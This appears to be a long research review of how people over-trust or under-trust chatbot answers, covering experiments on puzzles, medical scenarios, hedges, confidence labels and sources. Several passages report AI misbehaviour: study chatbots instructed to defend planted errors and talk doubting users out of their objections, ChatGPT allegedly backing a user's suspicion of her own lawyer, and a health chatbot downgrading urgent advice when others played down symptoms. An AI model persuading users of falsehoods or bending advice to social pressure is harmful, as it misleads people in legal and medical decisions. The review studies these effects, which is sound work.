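In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in how people scroll, type and copy. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22. Participants had 15 minutes for each task: ranking items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

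Participants had help from a chatbot based on GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to include plausible errors and defend them. For example, its summary said that sneezing flushes out cells, while the article said particulates. For the summary and trip tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance by the share of planted errors that remained in the finished work. For the ranking tasks, they compared each person's score with and without the chatbot. Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and five patterns stood out.

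| Behaviour | Heavier reliance | Lighter reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | Five or six copy-and-paste actions a minute, often whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes edited afterwards |
| Starting work (article, trip) | No careful first reading | Read the task before using the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Returned to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
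| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Went to particular phrases and corrected them |
| Doubting (ranking) | Paused, questioned the chatbot and accepted its reply | Pattern not found |

People who showed the last pattern sensed that something was wrong, but they raised their doubts with the chatbot that had made the error. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?", which was a good objection to its recommendation of matches there. One participant explained a disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". An ordinary chatbot might have admitted the mistake, because it would not have had instructions to defend it.

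These behaviours do not prove over-reliance. Pasting a whole paragraph carries its errors into the finished work, so the link between copying and planted errors is partly built into the measure. Participants also worked under time pressure and were told to use the chatbot. With a more accurate chatbot, the same quick copying might be efficient. Liu and colleagues found each pattern in only one or two of the tasks and say they have too little data to predict who will over-rely.

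### False answers from an organisation's chatbot

People also use chatbots on the websites of airlines, banks and hospitals, where they may assume that the organisation has checked what the chatbot tells them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to false answers in such settings. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong) from verifying the answer and from relying on it, and it separates trying to verify an answer from succeeding. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the people whom the chatbot talked out of their doubts were sceptical and tried to verify the answer, but failed.

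All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Researchers therefore often can't tell whether people who follow a wrong answer never doubted it or doubted it but checked it badly. No study in the review compared different kinds of content, so it is unknown whether customers question what a chatbot says about a refund policy more than what it says about opening hours.

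Blanchard and colleagues also found very little direct evidence from real customers or patients. Most of the experiments involved quizzes, product searches or simulated advice. In a well-known legal case, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, and Moffatt learned of the mistake when the airline refused the refund. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity.

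### What an error teaches

One error should lower a person's trust less when that trust is based on more experience. Suppose users estimate a chatbot's reliability from the share of right answers they have seen. After another error, someone who has seen nine right answers out of 10 would lower the estimate from 90% to 82%, while someone who has seen 90 out of 100 would lower it only to 89%. A regular user whose trust barely changes after a mistake may therefore be reasoning well.

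It also matters which answers users doubt after finding an error. An invented court case is a good reason to distrust a chatbot's other legal citations, but not its spelling. Users may accept the next invented case if they learn nothing from the first, but they will reject many right answers if they stop trusting the chatbot altogether.

In Ryser and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds of chatbot users had come across false answers. When asked how such errors affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Some lost trust during the survey itself, when the researchers showed them an example of a false answer. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," one wrote. The percentages therefore partly reflect how the survey itself affected trust.

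Other participants limited their distrust to certain uses. One went back to Google for information, and another still relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but never for important, complex questions on unfamiliar subjects. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but trusted it only 70% to 80% when it had to be correct.

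That participant's rule confuses trust with the need to check, since higher stakes don't in themselves make an answer less likely to be right. It may still lead to sensible behaviour, because people who follow it check more when errors would do the most harm.

Zhan and colleagues asked 220 ChatGPT users what they did after receiving false or misleading answers. They found that 54.1% kept using it as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% decided to stop. The true share who stop is probably higher, because the survey recruited only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months. Participants most often reported oversimplification (53.6%), compared with 39.6% for factual inaccuracies, so many of the answers were not plainly false.

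In follow-up interviews with 12 of the participants, some said their trust had grown as they discovered the chatbot's advantages, even though they had become more cautious about its answers.

### Looking for errors and not finding them

People may trust a chatbot more after looking for its faults. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the United States to talk with a chatbot and flag anything problematic, questionable or unfair. Across 551 conversations, participants often failed to find the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found any problems.

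This increase may be reasonable, because people who had expected constant errors and found few had reason to think better of the chatbot. But finding few errors in a short search is weak evidence of reliability. If a chatbot is wrong once in 50 answers, someone who reads 10 answers has an 82% chance of seeing no errors. Even when an error does appear, a lay user may not recognise it.

Tolsdorf says in the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* that lay users seem to lack effective ways to test a model's limits, especially for subtle problems such as implicit bias. Participants who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems. They may have looked less carefully or accepted doubtful answers.

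People who know that chatbots make mistakes don't necessarily look for them. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes interviews with people who had used a chatbot for advice on how to vote. Most knew something about chatbots' limits, but few questioned its claims, and none recalled a specific falsehood. Since so few questioned the claims, their failure to recall a falsehood is weak evidence that the chatbot made few errors.

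People lose trust when someone points out an error, as in the experiment that asked about the *Codex Seraphinianus*. Outside an experiment, nobody marks the answers, so users have to notice an error themselves before it can lower their trust.

### Learning over months

None of these studies followed the same users for months to see whether their trust came to match a chatbot's accuracy. Ryser and colleagues surveyed people once, relied on respondents' memories of earlier errors, and called for long-term research. The logs cover more than two years, but Biswas and Lin analysed each conversation separately and did not track how individual users changed. The experiments by Yazan, Liu and Tolsdorf and their colleagues measured behaviour or attitudes over a short period.

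A long-term study would need to record the answers users received, which of them were wrong, and which errors users discovered. Otherwise, rising trust could mean either that users had learned how reliable the chatbot was or that they had missed its mistakes. The study would also need to record model changes, because a user who learned to distrust an old model's arithmetic might keep doubting a new model that rarely gets sums wrong.

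## How often users rely too much or too little

In some experiments, unlike in the conversation logs, researchers mark both the chatbot's answer and the user's final answer as right or wrong. This lets them count over-reliance and under-reliance, and they find many cases of both.

### Following wrong answers to puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

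In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered the questions in a university laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o that they could choose to use. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Participants with the chat window opened it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed the chatbot 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

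| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own. Someone who had already decided on 10 cents and opened the chat to confirm it would count as following the chatbot. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, since it compares people who had a faulty chatbot with those who had none.

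Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence to 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. The chatbot was right about half the time, so people who had it answered about 51% of the questions correctly. Their confidence rose by 12 percentage points, but their accuracy rose by only about five. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

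The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. On a question they answered without the chatbot, 32.6% of the hurried group were right, compared with 46.9% of those with unlimited time. Hurried participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice were right 71.3% of the time when its answer was correct, but only 12.1% of the time when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they overrode 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't separate the effect of the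 money from that of the feedback. Feedback may have mattered more, since the chance of a prize alone did not make students more suspicious of a calculator that gave wrong answers.

### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep reasoning about the whole, as they might with a calculator. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same distinction and describes surrender as the point where the AI's output replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

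Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed its answer 73.2% of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. They overrode it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, which counted as offloading. In the other 7.1% of cases, they rejected its answer but still got the question wrong. The experiments didn't directly measure how carefully participants scrutinized the chatbot's answers. Someone who studied the explanation for a wrong answer and found it convincing was counted as surrendering, and someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation wasn't counted at all.

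Some of the evidence suggests a lack of scrutiny. People were less likely to follow wrong answers if they scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed thinking hard, and more likely to if they trusted AI more.

Even where people didn't scrutinise the answers, following a source that is usually right can be sensible. Shaw and Nave accept this and write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Nobody had told participants that the chatbot would give wrong answers on purpose, and they had good reason to expect ChatGPT to solve short puzzles. If a chatbot is right on a share p of the questions and people treat it as they did in the first experiment, their accuracy will be

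accuracy = 71.0% × p + 31.5% × (1 − p)

People working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. With a chatbot, the participants would exceed that score whenever the chatbot is right more than about 36% of the time, and they would answer 69% correctly if it were right 95% of the time. Their habit would therefore have improved their scores with almost any real chatbot, at least on puzzles like these.

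*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) suggests that a fairer test is whether people defer to a system more than its demonstrated capabilities justify. By that standard, a few seconds of thought may be enough for a familiar kind of puzzle but not for an obscure local rule.

People can apply that standard only if they find out how well the system has done. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. In a trial run, students answered only 47% of the two-option questions correctly, so participants had little knowledge to judge the advice by. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often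 it persuaded participants in the fifth.

Participants adjusted to a chatbot's record only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not reliably differ.

A chatbot's advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

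### Medical advice that gets lost

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain one or two of ten medical scenarios between August and October 2024. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions.

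Three groups had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios without a human user.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
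| Model named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Chatbot users chose the best action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about as often as the other group. All groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

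In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues concluded that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results support this for naming a condition, but the claim is too strong for deciding what to do, where the groups did equally well.

The table shows that much of the useful information never reached the participants. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when working alone, but only about 69% in conversation. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Several people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot could usefully answer.

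*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the models, which had enough medical knowledge to ask for the missing details but didn't. Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a related problem it calls the "preformulation gap", which is that tests usually begin after someone has turned a patient's worries into a clear medical question.

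The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Even after the chatbot had named the relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

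Leaving out a correct suggestion counts as under-reliance, but participants who did so didn't necessarily distrust the chatbot. Many may have been willing to believe it but unsure which of its suggestions was right. When the chatbot never named the condition, trusting it more would not have helped. Those participants needed to describe the symptoms more fully, or the chatbot needed to ask about them.

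People with some medical training seem to avoid many of these losses. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial of 68 students in which those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. For one rare disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. The students probably knew which symptoms to mention and could compare the model's suggestions with what they had learned.

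Members of the public might do better with the chatbots of late 2026 than with the 2024 models Bean and colleagues tested, but higher medical test scores wouldn't establish that. For some conditions, the 2024 models scored over 80% on exam questions, yet fewer than 20% of participants using them identified the condition. Language models playing the patients were not a good substitute for people either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

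Even newer products can give bad medical advice, and a patient who followed it would be relying on it too much. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 2026 evaluation in which ChatGPT Health told patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that required an emergency department. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its advice, usually to something less urgent, when family or friends played down the symptoms.

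### Ignoring right answers

In other experiments, people clearly saw the right answer and still decided against it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports on 240 people who judged whether asking prices for used cars were reasonable. They had all bought or considered used cars, but none worked in the trade. GPT-5.1's advice was right on 75% of the cars. The table shows what happened per 100 decisions, on average.

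| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed it | 54.2 | 15.3 |
| Participant overrode it | 20.8 | 9.7 |

Participants were right 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice. About two-thirds of their overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They made more mistakes by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. Although they rejected only 28% of the right advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice, the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong.

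*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) found a similar imbalance in 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT about quiz questions. In 46 of them (14.6%), the student ignored correct advice and got the question wrong. In 13 (4.1%), the student followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer. The second figure may be low because ChatGPT gave little incorrect advice, so it doesn't show that students were good at spotting it. In another 66 conversations (20.9%), students trusted ChatGPT's correct guidance but couldn't use it to reach the right answer.

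People may ignore good advice because they think too highly of their own judgement. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied this through the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate their performance. Participants who overestimated themselves tended to rely too little on an AI system. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time but believes it is 90%, and knows that a chatbot is right 80% of the time. They will keep their own answer whenever the two disagree, even though their trust in the chatbot is well calibrated.

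He and colleagues found that a tutorial gave people a more accurate view of their own ability and helped those who had overrated themselves rely on the AI more appropriately. However, the tutorial could make people who had underrated themselves rely on the AI less appropriately, perhaps because learning they were better than they had thought made them too ready to overrule it.

Using a chatbot may make people overrate their ability, since Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they could use one. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI weakens the usual links between the quality of people's work, how well they understand it and how good they think they are. If people take credit for a chatbot's right answers, they might later overrule it when they shouldn't, but none of these experiments tested that.

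Expertise gives people better grounds for overruling an AI, but it can also lead them to overrule it too often. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring with suggestions from an AI. In three of the four versions that showed suggestions, the tutors gave a wrong answer more often than the online recruits when the AI's suggestion was right.

### Do people and AI do better together?

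Both kinds of error reduce what people gain from working with an AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than chatbots. People working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

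*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, found a similar pattern for generative AI, which includes chatbots. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

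Such a shortfall can arise when the AI is better than the person but the person overrules its right answers or fails to tell it something important, as in the medical scenarios. It can also arise when the person is better but follows the AI's mistakes. The pooled figures don't show how much each contributes. They may also overstate the shortfall, because every experiment measures the person's and the AI's scores with some error, and picking the higher score afterwards sometimes means picking one that was higher by luck.

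Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work into separate parts, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division may not be the reason. The researchers used AI agents to find and select the papers and extract the figures. They checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI system reviewed more.

None of this means that a lay user should simply obey a chatbot, which at home depends on the user for the facts.

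### Harm outside experiments

Researchers know much less about how often people come to harm by following a chatbot's advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that studies of whether people follow chatbots' advice about symptoms mostly measure intentions rather than behavior. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of 94 ChatGPT answers to incomplete medical questions correct. The review notes that the test didn't measure whether the answers led to wrong diagnoses or delayed treatment.

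Individual cases show that harm is possible but not how common it is. In 2025, doctors in Washington State published the case of a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. The doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he recovered after treatment.

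The poisoning is well established, but the doctors never saw what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a correct answer about those uses without realising that was what he had asked about. As in the medical scenarios, the chatbot lacked a crucial fact, here that he planned to eat the substitute.

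In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI over the actions of a woman who allegedly believed ChatGPT over her own lawyer. She had settled a claim for disability benefits and later wanted to reopen it. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT supported her suspicion that her lawyer was misleading her, and that she then dismissed the lawyer and filed dozens of documents with the chatbot's help. Court records show that a judge refused to reopen her case. OpenAI has said that the lawsuit has no merit.

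### Which error costs more?

If people keep rejecting 28% of right answers and accepting 61% of wrong ones, as the car buyers did, under-reliance will cause a growing share of their mistakes as chatbots become more accurate.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Right answers rejected, per 100 | Wrong answers accepted, per 100 | How many times worse accepting a wrong answer must be to justify rejecting every answer |
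|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 21 | 15 | 3 |
| 95% | 26 | 3 | 19 |
| 98% | 27 | 1 | 49 |

The last column is the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. It assumes that the user can't check answers or tell good ones from bad ones. If a chatbot is right 75% of the time, the user should ignore its advice when accepting a wrong answer would do more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The best models of late 2026 can be right 98% of the time on complete questions with definite answers, which raises the threshold to 49 times as much harm. A ratio that high is hard to imagine for most everyday questions. It is plausible for a drug dose, but in that case the user should check the answer rather than ignore it.

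However, people's habits will probably change as chatbots improve. The remaining errors may be harder to notice, and people who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one. Suppose a chatbot is right 75% of the time and a user catches 40% of its errors, accepting 15 wrong answers per 100. If the chatbot improves to 98% and the user then catches only 10% of its errors, the number falls to 1.8, even though the user is less careful. But if the user also starts asking ten times as many questions, they will accept 18 wrong answers in the time they used to accept 15, and some of the new questions may be ones they would once have asked a doctor or a lawyer.

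The harm from rejecting a correct answer depends on what the user does instead. Someone who ignores a chatbot's correct advice about a rash and sees a doctor loses some time and perhaps some money, but someone who can't afford a doctor may go untreated or follow worse advice from a friend.

Distrusting a chatbot is not always safer than trusting it. Two people in the Oxford study described a bleed around the brain. One accepted the chatbot's wrong advice and the other rejected its right advice, so both would have stayed at home, which could be fatal.

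## What helps users tell good answers from bad ones

Someone who distrusts a chatbot avoids some of its wrong answers but also rejects some of its right ones. A remedy therefore helps people tell the two apart only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers without lowering acceptance of right ones. Many remedies lower both. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the overall effect depends on how often the chatbot is right:

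change in correct decisions = (share of answers that are right × change in acceptance of right answers) − (share that are wrong × change in acceptance of wrong answers)

Suppose a warning lowers users' acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 10 percentage points. If the chatbot is right half the time, a user who reads 100 answers will reject five more right ones and five more wrong ones, for no net gain. If it is right 95% of the time, the user will reject 9.5 more right answers and only 0.5 more wrong ones, on average. Most experiments on remedies make about half of the answers wrong, so a remedy that seems harmless in these experiments could leave users of a good chatbot worse off.

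### Hedged wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether a chatbot should express uncertainty. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictitious search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong.

One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw a hedge in place of the opening "Yes" or "No" in half of the answers. The hedges were in the first person for one of these groups, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

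| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically reliable difference. People in the first-person group accepted 48.0% of wrong answers with a hedge and 56.4% of those without one. For right answers, the figures were 89.2% and 92.2%. Impersonal hedges lowered acceptance of wrong answers more, from 67.2% to 52.0%, but also lowered acceptance of right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%. The researchers had not planned this breakdown, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

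People still relied on the AI considerably more than they should have when it hedged in the first person. On questions the AI got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 48.0% of the time, compared with 35.3% for people without the AI.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether an answer was right. They probably helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Random hedges would do harm if the system were more accurate. By the formula above, first-person hedges would stop helping once the system was right about 74% of the time, and impersonal ones at about 57%.

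First-person hedges also lowered people's willingness to use the system again from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, while impersonal hedges did not. Companies that want to keep their users therefore have a reason to choose impersonal hedges, even though they work less well.

### Confidence labels

The simulation by Steyvers and colleagues suggested that hedges are more useful when they appear mainly on wrong answers. Fregosi and colleagues tested a version of this idea with 184 people, who solved 20 logic puzzles alone and then saw advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right on half of the puzzles and came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the label correctly reflected whether the advice was right, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. The label was misleading on seven puzzles and medium on five.

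People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice on the puzzles with matching labels, and by 2 points on those with misleading labels. The researchers also calculated the ratio of harmful to helpful choices, where 1 means both were equally common. When people started with the right answer and received wrong advice, the ratio was 0.14 if the label was low and 0.46 if it was high. When they started with a wrong answer and received right advice, it was 0.53 if the label was high and 5.96 if it was low. A misleading "low" label therefore did serious harm by leading most people to reject advice that would have corrected them.

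People seem to have followed the label more than they judged the advice, so the label's accuracy limited how well they could tell good advice from bad. A real model's labels would fall between the two extremes, since its internal confidence only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. The experiment had no group that saw advice without labels, and everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap.

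Fregosi and colleagues expressed confidence in words because people disagree about what percentages mean. Even researchers have classed 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another. In earlier work on numerical confidence scores, people tended to trust advice scored above 80% and doubt advice scored below 60%. Another study found that exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, perhaps because they had given accurate scores too little weight. But exaggeration would also make the AI's errors more convincing.

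### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many now add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of each. In the study, 308 people in the United States saw eight factual questions with answers from a fictitious chatbot, and half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

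| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both kinds. Sources alone helped people tell them apart, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

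For an accurate chatbot, giving sources and an explanation works better than giving sources alone. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered 77% of questions correctly with both, compared with 71% with sources alone. Explanations make wrong answers more convincing, but this does little harm when few answers are wrong.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and only 45 opened one on all four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source accepted its answer 63.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who saw the links but did not open one. Careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. It is more surprising that people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer so often, since the sources were real and relevant.

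Explanations and sources also made people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. In those cases, average confidence rose from 4.92 out of 7 with neither to 5.61 with both, although only 23.1% of the final answers were right.

People were more cautious when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. Chen and colleagues' machine video made people warier of contradictions but did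 not help them pick the right answers.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. This might help people who read quickly, but it would not flag an error that a model makes consistently.

Explanations may fail to help users spot bad answers because checking an explanation is often as hard as answering the question. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task without it. Checking a quotation against a document the user already has takes less effort, but checking an explanation of an unfamiliar subject usually doesn't.

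### Help with checking a document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which everyone could check the AI's answers. They gave 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to each answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model.

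The table shows how long people took on the judgements they got right. The last two columns are calculated from the groups' average accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Help | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% |
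| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% |

The AI explanations nearly halved the time people took but left them worst at catching errors. This weakness did not show in overall accuracy, because people with AI explanations made up for many missed errors by rejecting almost no right answers. Overall accuracy ranged only from 80.8% to 85.7%, and the differences could be due to chance. The three paragraphs saved less time and made people reject more answers, both right and wrong, so they were not clearly better than the whole article.

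The model's instructions partly explain these results. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer, but they had asked the model to justify the answer. Even so, it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong. A model told to look for mistakes would probably have helped people catch more of them.

People trusted all three kinds of help about equally, at 5.5 to 5.7 out of 7. But the group that read AI explanations trusted the system behind the original answers much more than the group with whole articles did, at 5.4 compared with 4.1. Apparently, an explanation can make an answer more believable even when people don't trust the explanation more than other kinds of help. The type of help mattered little for simple facts, such as a study's location, but for summaries and lists, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with the AI explanation.

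Checking an answer is harder when it is not in a document the user already has. Yazan and colleagues found that people who visited more websites were no more accurate on questions where sources conflict.

### Warnings and statements of limits

In an experiment run in October 2023 and published in 2026, 508 German adults read a chatbot's advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half of them first read a general warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the advice. More than half of the participants failed a question about what they had been told, but excluding them did not change the result.

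All the advice in that experiment was accurate, so a fall in trust would not have been an improvement. The experiment shows that people can ignore a warning, but it did not test whether warnings help them reject inaccurate advice.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) found a small benefit in a study of 400 people. Participants first worked alone on two logic questions from the American law school admission test and counted the chickpeas or jelly beans in two photographs of jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it wrong. The advice came by itself, with a disclaimer, with its most uncertain words highlighted, or as hints instead of a direct answer.

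In general, these changes reduced over-reliance but also made people ignore more good advice. Only the disclaimer made reliance more appropriate, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the advice. It can also mislead, because a model's uncertainty may be about which of two synonyms to use and not about the fact.

A specific statement of an AI's limits might work better than a general warning. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, using an AI that classified photographs of skin lesions. Their 418 participants in Britain each saw 15 of its predictions, with scores for how likely a melanoma was and how reliable the prediction was. Before they began, one group saw no example predictions, while others saw strong ones, weak ones or both. The group that saw both also learned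 that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction for the same lesion.

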